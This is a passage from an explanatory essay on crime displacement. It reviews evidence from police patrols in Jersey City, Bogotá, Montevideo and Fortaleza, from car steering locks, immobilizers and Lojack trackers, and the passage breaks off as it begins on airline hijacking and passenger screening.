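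### Crime that nobody counted

All these figures depend on where researchers looked. According to *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025), a study of police crackdowns in Fortaleza, Brazil, an evaluation that ignores displacement overstates the total effect of a measure, and one that ignores diffusion understates it. But displacement may be impossible to detect. Clarke and Weisburd quote Ken Pease's argument that some burglars may turn to robbery, some to check fraud and some to drug dealing. The extra crimes would then be hard to tell from the normal variation in each type of crime, so even total displacement would go unnoticed.

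The estate with the new locks shows how this could happen. It had 80 fewer crimes, but 10 reappeared next door. Suppose the other 70 also reappeared, spread evenly over ten other districts or kinds of crime that each had 1,000 cases a year. Each count would rise by 7, or 0.7%, which would be hard to notice because chance alone commonly moves a count of that size by 30 or more. The quotient would still be −0.125, so the evaluator would report that seven eighths of the gain had survived even though all 80 crimes had moved.

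The problem could be worse if the missing crimes had moved to the control area. With 70 more crimes there, displacement would make the estate's improvement look larger than before and shrink the quotient to about −0.03. *Civilianized safety practitioners reduce crime and disorder*, a San Francisco study, guarded against this by repeating its analysis without the intersections next to the ones where the practitioners worked.

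The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* warns that displaced crime can go unnoticed in a buffer that is too large, because it is only a small part of all the crime there. A buffer that is too small misses crime that moved beyond it. Even a well-chosen buffer can mislead if some offenders move into it while others avoid it, since the two effects may cancel out in the crime count.

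Most follow-up periods are also shorter than two years, and some offenders need time to adapt. Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield found this delay in a 2004 study of gates that closed off the alleys behind houses. Burglars eventually made more use of front doors and other ways in, a change that a short study could have missed. The gates were still worth having, because burglary in the area fell substantially overall.

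A check of neighboring streets would miss crime that shifts to other offenses or other people. One study in CREST's *The Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention Measures*, a review from a British security research center, found that vehicle theft, bicycle theft, robbery and theft from the person all increased after people installed anti-burglary devices. In another study, new security measures at the port of Rotterdam led cocaine traffickers to work with port employees, who bypassed checks or passed on information and access cards. In Washington, Cahill could not find out where the residents of the rebuilt housing had gone, because the housing authority had scattered them across the city. Her quotients show that crime fell around the old sites, but not whether any of it moved with the residents.

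Earlier studies focused narrowly on neighboring streets. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits in large-scale geographic areas* (Telep and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 43 studies of measures that covered medium-sized or large areas and found that displacement was not common there either. This makes it less likely that the earlier studies missed a lot of crime just beyond their buffers. The review does less to answer Pease, because the burglars he described had changed offenses.

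Researchers could study displacement more directly by asking offenders what they did next, but by 2014 only two evaluations were known to have interviewed any. Both dealt with prostitution, and one also covered drug dealing. Those interviewed mostly gave reasons for not moving, such as the distance to the next suitable area or the danger of working on somebody else's territory. Nobody had done the same for burglars or car thieves, and there is no list of active offenders from which to draw a fair sample.

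## Extra police on selected streets in Jersey City and Bogotá

Guerette and Bowers left police tactics out of their count of situational measures. One of the most studied police tactics is hot spots policing, in which officers spend extra time on the few streets where crime is most common. More than 90% of police agencies in the United States use some version of it, according to *Improving Security through Concentrated Policing in Bogotá, Colombia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that tests public policies. Offenders should be able to avoid a patrol easily by walking to a street without one. Researchers in Jersey City, New Jersey, looked for this and found that crime fell on the surrounding streets too. In a much larger experiment in Bogotá, Colombia, researchers found signs that crime rose on the surrounding streets.

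### Two street markets in Jersey City

Most evaluations test a tactic and treat displacement as a secondary question. Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues made it the main subject of *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (2026, a reprint of a 2006 study). They chose one area with a street drug market and one with street prostitution. Police worked both areas intensively but kept the operation out of the neighboring streets, which served as buffers.

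Observers then watched the streets in the target and buffer areas in more than 6,000 sessions of 20 minutes each. Police records would have been a poor substitute, because buyers and sellers are unlikely to report drug sales. The records mostly show where officers made arrests, so a crackdown can make crime appear to rise in the target area while a shift into the buffer goes unnoticed. The researchers supplemented these observations with interviews and ethnographic fieldwork.

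The Jersey City study found that crime did not simply move around the corner. It was more likely that the benefits of the extra policing spread to the surrounding buffer areas. This fits the few interviews with people in the drug and sex trades, who gave distance and other people's territory as reasons not to move. Sellers in a street market also depend on customers knowing where to find them, so a seller who moves alone may lose most of his business.

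The study covered only two target areas, so it can't show how often this happens. Weisburd and colleagues limit their conclusion to drug and prostitution markets and to the immediate surroundings. They could have missed a dealer who moved across town.

### 1,919 streets in Bogotá

In January 2016 a new mayor took office in Bogotá after promising to concentrate city services on the streets with the most crime. Blattman, Green and colleagues designed an experiment with the city, which they describe in the working paper *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2017, revised 2018). They started with 1,919 street segments, each the stretch between two intersections. They randomly assigned 756 to get extra police and 201 to get better city services, such as trash collection and street light repairs. These counts include 75 segments that got both.

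The extra policing lasted eight months and added 77 minutes of patrol a day to the usual 92. Officers made at least six visits a day of about 15 minutes each, mostly in daylight, and did their normal work of checking identity papers and searching people who looked suspicious. They made no more arrests on these streets than elsewhere, so any effect had to come from offenders staying away.

The estimates below give the change in reported crimes over the eight months, compared with what would have happened without the program.

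| Program | Crimes counted | On the chosen streets | On streets within 250 m | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra police | All | −75 | +886 | +811 |
| Extra police | Violent only | −50 | +66 | +16 |
| City services | All | −27 | +43 | +16 |
| City services | Violent only | −10 | −183 | −193 |
| Total | All | −102 | +928 | +827 |
| Total | Violent only | −60 | −117 | −177 |

The largest number in the table comes from a very small effect per street. The roughly 52,000 streets near the extra patrols averaged 0.017 more crimes than expected, or one more for every 59 streets. The increase could be due to chance, since the 90% confidence interval for the net change in all crime runs from 463 fewer crimes to 1,874 more.

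Displacement alone also can't explain these estimates, because moving 102 crimes off the chosen streets would not add 928 nearby. The figures give a weighted displacement quotient of about −9. Either the patrols drove away far more crime than estimated, or the nearby increase was much smaller, or part of that increase had another cause.

One possible cause of the increase in crime on nearby streets is that police spent less time there. The city hired no new officers, so the extra time on two streets in a patrol area came from the other 128 or so, which each lost a little over a minute a day. Blattman and colleagues consider this too small to matter, but the increase was also small, at 0.017 crimes per street. They estimate that an extra hour of patrol a day prevents about 0.1 crimes per street over the eight months. At that rate, the lost minute would explain roughly a tenth of the increase.

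The best results came from the 75 streets that got both programs. The estimated fall in reported crime there was 57% in the 2018 revision and 45.6% in the published version, according to *Micro Places*, a summary by CEBCP, a policing research center. Extra patrols and better lighting might reinforce each other. But 75 streets is a small group, and by chance they had more crime than the others before the experiment began. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) therefore treat this result with caution in a later draft.

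### What the citywide estimates rule out

The 2019 draft concludes that the two programs can't have reduced total crime in Bogotá by more than 2–3%, and the published article, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), puts the limit at 2%. But the chosen streets had little of the city's crime to begin with. Comparison streets in the experiment averaged 0.743 reported crimes each over the eight months. At that rate, the 882 streets that got at least one program would have had about 655 crimes, or roughly 2% of the about 39,000 in the whole city. Even if the programs had ended all crime on those streets without displacing any, the citywide total would have fallen by only about 2%. The limit is therefore better evidence against a large diffusion of benefits to tens of thousands of other streets than against an effect on the chosen streets.

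Police records also contain only about a fifth of the crimes in Bogotá, partly because victims usually have to file a report at one of 19 stations. The researchers surveyed about 24,000 people and found no sign that extra patrols had changed how willing people were to report crimes.

The 2019 draft also reports a 5% fall in homicides and rapes across the city, or about 60 fewer crimes, with a 90% confidence interval from 165 fewer to 39 more. (The draft's introduction gives 1% for the same 60 crimes, but the 2018 revision equates 86 crimes with 7%, so 5% is probably right.) Blattman and colleagues did not repeat the claim in the abstract of the published article.

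If the fall was real, the program may have been worthwhile even though total crime didn't drop. The estimates amount to about 990 more property crimes and 177 fewer violent ones, and many people would accept that exchange if the violent crimes prevented included 60 killings and rapes. This would be close to what Barr and Pease call benign displacement. But the exchange is less attractive because the researchers counted violent robbery as a property crime.

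### Why nearby streets blur the estimates

In an ordinary trial, researchers compare treated cases with untreated ones and assume that treating one case doesn't affect the others. This assumption fails if patrols move crime to untreated streets. Suppose two neighboring streets would each have had ten crimes, and patrols on the first move two of those crimes to the second. The first street then has eight crimes and the second has twelve. A simple comparison would credit the patrols with preventing four crimes, although they prevented none.

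Blattman and colleagues therefore needed comparison streets farther away. Of the 1,163 streets in the experiment that were not assigned extra police, 705 were within 250 meters of a street that was. Another 294 were between 250 and 500 meters away, and only 164 were farther. The two more distant groups had similar amounts of crime, so the researchers combined them, but this left only 458 streets for the comparison.

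Those 458 streets also differed from the rest. High-crime streets are concentrated in the center of Bogotá, where almost any random draw puts extra police within 250 meters of every street, so streets with no extra police nearby are more often in quieter districts. To correct for this, the researchers gave more weight to streets that had been unlikely to end up in their group, such as a central street that happened to have no extra patrols nearby.

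Weighting also can't fix the problem that neighboring streets usually end up in the same group, because if one street is close to an extra patrol, the next one probably is too. Anything else that happens in the area, such as a new nightclub opening or a feud between gangs, will then affect both streets and may look like an effect of the patrols. The experiment has thousands of streets, but in this respect it is more like an experiment on a few dozen neighborhoods. Blattman and colleagues call this "fuzzy clustering", because the neighborhoods have no fixed borders that a standard statistical correction could use.

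To see how large an effect chance could produce, the researchers used a computer to repeat the random draw thousands of times, assuming that the programs did nothing. The estimated effects in these simulations were often sizable, and they varied more once the calculation allowed for crime moving nearby. Their average wasn't zero, so the researchers subtracted it from their real estimates. By this test, about 11% of the time chance alone would produce an increase in crime near the extra patrols as large as the one the researchers found.

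The finding of displacement also depended on a rule the researchers set before the experiment, which was to ignore effects on nearby streets unless a test gave a probability below 10%. Some of their tests came out almost exactly at 10%, and they acknowledge that slight changes could have led them to leave nearby streets out of the main analysis.

### How unusual Bogotá is

Most other studies of hot spots policing found results closer to Jersey City's. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests, 62 of which reported a noteworthy fall in crime or disorder. The average reduction was small, and smaller still in randomized experiments. Crime in the surrounding areas was more likely to fall than to rise. A 2011 review by Kate Bowers and colleagues also found that the benefits spread to nearby areas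 more often than crime was displaced there. A 2014 review by Telep and colleagues found that displacement was uncommon over larger areas as well.

Blattman and colleagues doubt that these reviews settle the question. Half of the studies of hot spots policing had fewer than 30 treated places, too few to detect even a fairly large shift of crime to other streets. Many also looked for displaced crime only one or two blocks away. The increase on each street in Bogotá was too small for a study of 30 places to detect. Pooling many small studies makes small shifts easier to detect, but not shifts to streets farther away than any of the studies measured.

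The Bogotá result doesn't contradict the reviews outright. In an earlier edition of Braga's review, crime in nearby areas fell by an average of 0.104 standard deviations. That is just inside the 90% interval for extra policing in Bogotá, which runs from a reduction of 0.110 to an increase of 0.124. Newer evidence from Latin America is especially useful because 51 of the 65 studies in the 2019 review come from the United States.

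### Robbery patrols in Montevideo

Uruguay began a program called PADO in April 2016 to reduce robbery in Montevideo and the surrounding region. Officers volunteered in return for extra pay. At first they patrolled on foot in groups of two or three between 5 p.m. and 1 a.m., when robberies were most common. *Hot Spots, Patrolling Intensity, and Robberies* (Cabrera, Cid and Veneri, 2026) divided Montevideo into squares 200 meters wide and used signals from police radios to measure where officers actually were. In squares added to the program, police presence rose by 48% and robberies fell by 23%, compared with squares that were never in it.

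The researchers looked for displacement after four changes to the patrol map in 2018. Newly patrolled squares each had about 0.10 fewer robberies a week and adjacent squares had 0.01 fewer, so there was no sign of robbers moving next door. An adjacent square covers most of the 250 meters within which crime seemed to rise in Bogotá, so distance can't easily explain the different results.

However, there were 711 adjacent squares and only 255 newly patrolled ones, counting each change of the map separately. The 95% margin of error includes an increase of up to 0.02 robberies a week per adjacent square, or 14 a week across all 711, compared with the 26 that disappeared from the patrolled squares. The best estimate is that no robberies moved next door, but the margin of error is wide enough that about half of them could have.

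Montevideo's program was not an experiment either. The authorities chose which squares to patrol, and they may have picked some after a rise in robberies that would have ended anyway. Robberies in the chosen squares had followed the same trend as elsewhere during the four weeks before the patrols began, which makes this less likely, but four weeks is a short time to judge by.

### Surprise roadblocks in Fortaleza

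In Fortaleza, Brazil, police instead blocked a street for five or six hours, stopped about 100 vehicles, and checked for drunk drivers, invalid licenses, drugs and weapons. They did this 3,423 times in 2012 and 2013, changing the place and time so that drivers wouldn't know where to expect them.

*Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* estimates that an average roadblock reduced violent crime in the small area where it stood by 35%. Crime rose by 6% just after the police left, perhaps because some offenders had waited for them to go, but a reduction over the next two or three days offset that increase. The paper found no shift to other blocks up to 1.5 km away. The police did not place the roadblocks at random, but they chose the sites for traffic enforcement rather than in response to crime waves, so it is less likely that crime was about to fall there anyway.

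Unpredictability may be part of the explanation. Over eight months, a thief in Bogotá could learn which streets had extra patrols, even though the city never published a list. In Fortaleza, moving a few blocks gave a thief no assurance of safety, because he could not predict where the next roadblock would be. The British bus cameras relied on the same uncertainty.

### Do crimes with a lasting motive move more easily?

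Blattman and colleagues suggest that displacement depends on how long the motive for a crime lasts. A thief who needs money still needs it after a patrol interrupts him, so he looks for another street. A man who is about to hit someone outside a bar may calm down if the police walk past, and he is unlikely to look for another victim. The mayor's office attributed 81% of Bogotá's homicides in 2015 to fights, 12% to contract killings and 5% to robberies.

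They also cite studies from Mexico, where a crackdown on drug trafficking pushed it into neighboring municipalities, and India, where drunk drivers took other roads when police set up checkpoints. The drivers still wanted to get home, so a motive doesn't have to involve profit to cause displacement, as long as it outlasts the encounter with the police.

In Bogotá, the totals fit the theory, since property crime rose and violent crime fell, but the separate estimates for the two programs fit it much less well. Extra police prevented about 50 violent crimes on the chosen streets, but about 66 more occurred on nearby streets, so violence seems to have moved as well. Almost all of the net fall in violence was on streets near those where the city had improved its services. But residents of the improved streets hardly noticed any difference, and the researchers couldn't see one in before-and-after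 photographs. It is hard to believe that such modest trash collection prevented 183 violent crimes on other streets.

These estimates are uncertain and depend on how the researchers treat the 75 streets that got both programs. If they assume the two programs can reinforce each other, violence also falls near the extra patrols. Because the theory holds up in only one of these two reasonable calculations, it still needs other evidence.

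Other cities provide little support for the theory. Drug dealers and prostitutes in Jersey City had a lasting need for money, but their trade didn't move to nearby streets. Robbers in Montevideo wanted money too, but robberies didn't detectably rise in neighboring areas. *Hot spots policing in a high crime environment* found that in an experiment in Medellín, Colombia, car thefts fell both on patrolled streets and at nearby hot spots, for a citywide reduction of about 11%. Fortaleza is harder to classify. The study there counted 68,243 violent crimes in two years, but the city had only about 2,000 killings in 2013, so most of the crimes must have been less serious. If many were robberies, they too are evidence against the theory.

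A lasting motive may be necessary for displacement, but the offender also needs somewhere else to go, as the three predictors from research on locks and lighting imply. A Bogotá phone thief can find pedestrians on the next street, whereas a dealer in Jersey City would need new customers and perhaps a rival's permission. This would explain why sellers in a street market stay put despite a strong reason to keep earning. It doesn't explain Montevideo, where robbers presumably could also have found pedestrians on the next street.

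The type and amount of policing may explain more of that difference. Bogotá's police were on the chosen streets about 12% of the day instead of 6%, and they came in short visits that an offender could wait out. In Montevideo the patrols began during the hours when robbers were most active. In Essex, England, police added only about 10 minutes of patrol a day near recent burglaries, with no apparent effect on crime. Studies of round-the-clock police guards in parts of London and Buenos Aires found no sign that crime moved elsewhere. Nobody has separated these explanations by running the same patrols in one city against robbery on some streets and drug markets on others.

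## Car locks, immobilizers and hidden trackers

Unlike police officers, who can't be on every street, locks can be on every car if a government requires them. Whether locks prevent theft or shift it to other cars depends largely on coverage, the share of possible targets that have a given defense. If only some cars have the lock and thieves can tell which ones, they can steal a car without it. Governments have introduced the same devices at different speeds, so researchers can compare the effects of low, rising and nearly complete coverage.

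### Steering locks in West Germany and Britain

A steering-column lock holds the wheel in place once the driver removes the key. In the early 1960s West Germany required one on every car, including cars already on the road, and thefts dropped sharply. Britain required them from 1971, but only on new cars. Thieves there turned to older cars, and total theft kept rising.

In *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a study for Britain's Home Office, Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016) still count steering locks as one of only two devices that clearly reduced vehicle theft. In England and Wales the locks slowed the rise in theft but didn't stop it, and they seem to have worked only for a limited time. Theft changed much more abruptly in West Germany because a large share of cars there got locks within a very short period.

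A rule for new cars takes effect slowly. If a car lasts about 14 years, the rule reaches roughly 7% of the cars on the road each year and takes about seven years to cover half of them. Until then, a British thief who found a steering wheel locked could usually find an older car without a lock nearby, and a joyrider probably didn't mind the difference at all. Like the burglar choosing between a door and a window, the thief had a second option that was hardly harder than the first, so the lock on the new car did little to prevent theft.

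### The European immobilizer rule

The other device that clearly worked was the electronic engine immobilizer, which keeps the engine from starting without the right key. Before immobilizers, a thief could start a car by connecting the ignition wires by hand. In November 1995 the European Union adopted a rule requiring immobilizers in all new passenger cars from October 1998. Manufacturers began to comply early, and the share of new Dutch cars with the device rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998.

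Comparing total thefts before and after the rule would be a poor test. Car theft had surged in the early 1990s, partly because the opening of Eastern Europe gave thieves a new market, and the surge may be why the EU acted. Comparing new cars with old ones wouldn't be much better, because a car's risk of theft changes with age whether or not it has an immobilizer.

Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, got around this by using the year of manufacture. They followed 24 models in Dutch records of stolen cars from 1995 to 2008. The immobilizer became standard on the Volkswagen Golf in 1995 but on the Ford Escort only in 1998, so a Golf built in 1996 had one and an Escort of the same year usually didn't. By comparing many such cases, they could allow for each model's usual theft rate, the car's age, the year it was built and the year of the theft. Any remaining difference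 in theft rates should be the effect of the immobilizer, provided no other security feature arrived equally suddenly in the same models.

An earlier version of *The engine immobiliser* reports that cars with an immobilizer had a 72% lower risk of theft. Older cars without one had a 26% higher risk once protected versions of the same model were on sale. The difference is a net reduction of 46%, which the abstract rounds to 50%. The published version (2016) puts it at 40%.

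The working paper's percentage reductions are too large because they are differences in the natural logarithm of the theft rate. This hardly matters for small differences, but a drop of 0.72 in the logarithm leaves *e*^(−0.72), or about 0.49, of the original rate, which is a fall of 51%. The raw averages agree with this, at 1.87 thefts a year per 1,000 cars with the device and 3.89 per 1,000 without it. The same conversion gives an increase of 30% for older cars and a net reduction of 37%, close to the published 40%.

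The net figure is also easy to misread. It compares a protected car with an unprotected one before the change, so it describes a country where every car has an immobilizer. While older cars are still on the road, their extra risk cancels part of the gain. Write *c* for coverage and set thefts without any immobilizers at 1:

thefts = 0.63*c* + 1.30(1 − *c*)

At half coverage this gives 0.96, a reduction of only about 4%. At three-quarters it gives 0.80, and at full coverage 0.63. (The formula breaks down at low coverage, where it has total thefts going up. A few blocked thieves spread over a large number of old cars can't raise the risk of each one by 30%.)

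These numbers are rough, mainly because the estimate for older cars is imprecise. The data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from almost zero to about two thirds. If the true increase was small, the immobilizer substantially reduced theft well before half the cars had it.

An immobilizer adds about 50 euros to the cost of a car, and *The engine immobiliser* estimates that 34 cars need one to avert a single theft, so averting a theft costs 1,700 euros. That is less than the cost of a car theft to society, which ranges from about 5,000 to 12,000 euros in the estimates van Ours and Vollaard collected for the working paper. The figure of 34 cars seems to assume that every car has an immobilizer. If a car lasts 14.5 years and immobilizers cut a theft rate of 0.5% a year by 40%, they avert 0.029 thefts per car, or one for every 34 or 35 cars. The first immobilizers probably averted fewer,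 since some thieves took an older car instead.

### What thieves did instead

Thieves could often recognize an unprotected car. Dutch license plates show roughly how old a car is, and a redesigned model is easy to tell from the one it replaced. The last cars built before the immobilizer became standard had fewer thefts than slightly older ones, perhaps because they looked like the protected cars that came next.

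Some thieves stole keys from jackets in restaurants, from changing rooms and car showrooms, and from people's homes. Others hauled the car away on a flatbed truck. Van Ours and Vollaard think only a minority switched to such methods, and they found no sign of a shift to stealing motorcycles, whose theft rate had been falling since at least 1995. But Morgan and colleagues warn that some of the remaining thieves turned to robbery and to burglary for car keys. This displacement is malign in Barr and Pease's sense, because a household that would have lost only a parked car now also suffers a burglary.

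The immobilizer also worked best on cheap cars. The estimated reduction in theft for city cars and other economy models was about twice that for mid-size cars, and for executive cars such as the BMW 5-series it was too small to distinguish from zero. Professionals who steal expensive cars to sell have a stronger motive and more skill than someone who steals a car to get home after a night out, and motive and skill are two of the three predictors of displacement.

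Most thieves have to drive a car away to steal it, so starting the engine is close to a necessary step. Morgan and colleagues think this explains why immobilizers worked so well. Someone who wants a bag on the back seat can break a window, and the evidence that better security reduced thefts from inside vehicles is less clear. Two people can lift a motorcycle into a van without starting it. From 1999, motorcycle thefts in England and Wales stayed about level while car thefts fell steeply.

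### Seven countries at half coverage

Immobilizers appeared between 1988 and 1992 in all seven countries that Morgan and colleagues studied, but took eight to 14 years to reach half the vehicles on the road. The table compares recorded vehicle thefts in the five years before and after that point.

| Country | Half of vehicles protected | Change in the five years before | Change in the five years after |
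|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 2000 | −33% | −41% |
| Scotland | 2000 | −31% | −35% |
| Netherlands | 2000 | −5% | −44% |
| Sweden | 2000 | +9% | −39% |
| Australia | 2000 | +9% | −46% |
| United States | 2006 | −2% | −34% |
| Canada | 2006 | −6% | −46% |

Thefts fell by about 40% everywhere once half the vehicles had immobilizers, regardless of the earlier trend. In Australia, thefts had risen until 2001, more than a decade after the first immobilizers appeared. The Home Office study suggests that thieves there still had plenty of unprotected cars to steal and that other causes were also pushing crime up.

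The formula predicts a fall of about 4% by the time coverage reaches half, and recorded Dutch thefts fell by 5%, though the match may be a coincidence. Under the formula, going from half to full coverage would reduce thefts by only about a third, so something besides immobilizers probably contributed to the 44% fall that followed.

Five of the seven countries also reached half coverage in the same year, so anything else that reduced car theft across rich countries after 2000 would produce the same pattern. The United States and Canada are a more useful test because they reached half coverage six years later and their thefts also fell later. But the American coverage figure is in doubt. Van Ours and Vollaard estimate that only about a third of American cars had an immobilizer around 2010. If they are right, thefts in the United States fell by 34% well before half the cars were protected. Either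 immobilizers can reduce theft that much with less than half coverage, or much of the American decline had another cause.

England and Wales provide weaker evidence that immobilizers reduced theft, because theft there peaked in 1993, when fewer than 5% of vehicles had one. Thefts of cars without any security also fell during the first years of the decline. Morgan and colleagues attribute between a quarter and a half of the total drop to immobilizers in two exploratory models, but caution that they had no control group.

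Immobilizers spread slowly partly because governments chose to leave older vehicles out of the national rules in the table, and few owners fitted immobilizers to cars they already had. Western Australia first offered subsidies, and when only some owners took them up, it made immobilizers compulsory on older cars as well. Morgan and colleagues think other governments could have prevented more crime by covering all vehicles from the start, as West Germany had with steering locks.

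### Sending the thief next door

When a lock protects its owner by sending the thief to a neighbor, the owner's interests conflict with those of the street as a whole. Shavell (1991) analyzes this conflict in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, using an economic model of households and thieves. He calls the benefit of sending a thief elsewhere the diversion effect. It arises only if the thief can see the precaution, such as iron bars on a window, before he chooses a target.

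Suppose a street of ten houses has one burglary a year, in which the burglar takes goods worth 1,000 euros. Each household expects to lose 100 euros a year. Bars cost 60 euros a year, and the burglar avoids houses that have them. The first owner to put up bars pays 60 euros to avoid an expected loss of 100, while each neighbor's expected loss rises to about 111. The neighbors now have more reason to buy bars too. Once all ten houses have them, the bars no longer divert the burglar to another house. If he then comes half as often, each household loses 50 euros a year on average and pays 60 for the bars, which leaves it 10 euros worse off than when nobody had any. Yet no owner would want to be the first to remove them, because the burglar would then target that house.

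If bars cost 40 euros instead of 60, they would be worth buying for the street as a whole, because the fall in burglary, which Shavell calls the deterrence effect, would be worth more than the bars cost. So people may buy too much or too little visible protection, depending on how much of the benefit comes from diversion.

Households buy too little hidden protection. A burglar can't see a safe from outside, so it doesn't divert him to another house, and it helps its owner only by reducing what the burglar takes. If many households have safes, burglary pays less everywhere and some burglars give up. But one more safe has almost no effect on how much burglary pays, so a household deciding for itself ignores the benefit to everyone else.

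### Lojack in the United States

Lojack is a radio transmitter about the size of a deck of cards, hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. It went on sale in Massachusetts in 1986 and in eleven more American markets by the end of 1994. Cars with Lojack had no sticker to indicate it, so thieves could not tell which cars had one.

According to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, police recovered 95% of stolen cars fitted with Lojack, compared with about 60% of stolen cars overall. After Lojack arrived, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area. These falls include the effects of anything else that was reducing theft at the time. In the working paper *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*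 (1998), Ayres and Levitt tried to isolate Lojack's effect and estimated that every three units in central cities prevented one theft a year. Other crimes hardly changed when Lojack arrived, which is evidence that a general decline in crime doesn't explain the drop in car theft.

In a city with 100,000 cars, 2,000 of them with trackers, that estimate would mean about 670 fewer thefts a year. Trackers in so few cars can have this effect because they expose chop shops, garages that take stolen cars apart for their parts. Someone who steals a single car has only a 2% chance of picking one with a tracker, but a chop shop handles many cars, and one transmitter is enough to lead the police to it. If it takes in 50 cars, the chance that at least one has a tracker is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. In Los Angeles alone, Lojack led to the breakup of 53 chop shops. Immobilizers, by contrast, seem to have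 worked only by making theft harder, since the share of vehicle crimes that police in England and Wales solved barely changed as immobilizers spread.

Lojack can work even when offenders know how few cars have it, whereas the cameras on British buses depended on offenders overestimating how many buses were protected. A chop shop owner who knew that exactly 2% of cars had a tracker still couldn't tell which cars to avoid.

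Ayres and Levitt estimate that in high-crime areas, one more Lojack tracker brought society benefits worth about fifteen times its cost. The buyer received less than a tenth of those benefits, and the rest went to other car owners and their insurers. Shavell's model predicts that people will buy too little of such a product. Some insurers offered discounts, but these were far too small to make up the difference.

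### Ford's trackers in Mexico

Lojack came to Mexico through an exclusive deal with Ford. Between 2001 and 2004 Ford installed it free of charge in nine of its models, but only in four states, which included the country's two largest metropolitan areas. Ford's dealers advertised which models had it, so thieves knew which cars to avoid even though the device itself was hidden.

Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' theft reports to track thefts in four groups of cars. The margins of error in the table follow from his standard errors.

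| Cars | Thefts a year before | Estimated change | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford models with Lojack, in the four states | 247 | −119 | ±4 |
| Other models, in the four states | 3,873 | −298 | ±463 |
| The same Ford models, in other states | 42 | +22 | ±10 |
| Other models, in other states | 824 | +42 | ±96 |

Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%. Thefts of the same models rose by 52% in states where Ford sold them without Lojack, and by 156% in the nearest of those states, within about 320 km. The 22 extra thefts offset 18% of the 119 that Lojack prevented. The trade in stolen parts is a likely reason, since a customer who needs a door for a Ford Windstar can't use one from another model.

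The 18% estimate covers 22 of the 119 thefts, leaving 97 unaccounted for. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear shift to other car models, but the margins of error are so wide that all 97 thefts could have shifted to them. His earlier working paper, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), had instead concluded that nearly all the prevented thefts moved to neighboring states, mostly to other car models. The 2013 version used a different statistical model and somewhat different data, and the increase in thefts of other car models was no longer distinguishable from chance. So the evidence that thieves went looking for unprotected Fords is fairly good, but the total amount of displacement is uncertain.

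More than half of car thefts in Mexico happened at gunpoint, which gave Lojack an advantage over immobilizers there. A robber who forces the driver to hand over the key can start a car that has an immobilizer, but if the car has Lojack, the police can still track it before he gets rid of it.

The Mexican program also shows how much of the protection comes from thieves not knowing which cars are tracked. Ford paid for the first year of tracking. After that, owners had to pay about $100 a year, and only 60% did. Thieves couldn't tell who had renewed, and the reduction in theft was almost as large in the second year (44%) as in the first (51%). Gonzalez-Navarro suggests that coverage beyond a few percent may add little when thieves can't see which cars have the device. Ford could perhaps have protected its customers nearly as well by fitting trackers to a random fraction of the cars.

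Ford had hoped that free trackers would sell more cars, but they didn't, and it dropped the program in 2006. The Lojack company then offered the device to any car owner in Mexico, as it did in the United States. Gonzalez-Navarro expected this to reduce theft for everyone, since thieves could no longer tell from a car's model whether it might have a tracker.

### How protection ages

Even when every car has a device, the protection lasts only as long as the device works. Immobilizers held up unusually well. In the Dutch data, they were about as effective in cars built ten years after they became standard as in the first cars that had them. But requiring the same kind of barrier in every car gives thieves a strong reason to find a way past it. After about ten years, some learned to take over a car's electronics and start the engine without the original key. This took preparation and technical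 knowledge that most casual thieves didn't have.

By 2015 vehicle crime in England and Wales was about a fifth of its level in the mid-1990s. Morgan and colleagues asked why so few thieves were using the new methods even though the equipment was already for sale. Perhaps there were fewer would-be thieves, or perhaps the need to buy equipment in advance deterred them, or street cameras and license-plate readers did. The explanation that worried them most was that few thieves knew about the methods yet.

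Keyless cars have since made one such method common in Britain. These cars unlock and start when they detect a radio signal from the owner's key. One thief holds a receiver near the house, picks up the signal of a key lying in the hall, and relays it to an accomplice beside the car. The immobilizer then lets the car start, as it would if the owner were there. By making cars more convenient to start, manufacturers weakened the immobilizer at the step where it had been most useful. Some newer keys stop transmitting when they are left still, which prevents the relay, but older keys remain in use for as long as their cars do.

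American law never required immobilizers, and Hyundai and Kia left them out of many of their cheaper cars for about a decade after most other manufacturers had made them standard. The same companies installed them in Canada, where the law had required them on new vehicles since 2007. For years the cars sold in the United States without them attracted little attention. Then, from 2021, videos on social media showed how to steal them without any electronics, by breaking open the steering column and starting the engine with a USB plug. Thefts of these models rose sharply, and teenagers committed many of them.

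The cars were as easy to steal in 2015 as in 2022, so the missing immobilizers alone can't explain the timing of the thefts. The difference was that more people knew the method by 2022. Hyundai and Kia responded with a software update that kept the engine from starting after the owner had locked the car with the key fob. They also gave away steering-wheel locks. A would-be thief can see through the window whether a car has one, and which cars nearby don't.

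## Airport metal detectors and the terrorism that followed

Many car thieves seem to have given up when cars became harder to start. Terrorist groups are a harder test of what a defense is worth once attackers avoid it. They can plan for months, their members have different skills, and a failed attack doesn't remove their reason for the next one. Blattman and colleagues expected lasting motives like this to cause displacement. The best-known test is airline passenger screening, which became compulsory in the United States in January 1973.

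### Hijackings before and after screening

In May 1961 a hijacker diverted a Miami–Key West flight to Cuba, in the first recorded hijacking of an American airliner. Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, counts seven more by the end of 1967 and 124 from 1968 to 1972, including failed attempts.

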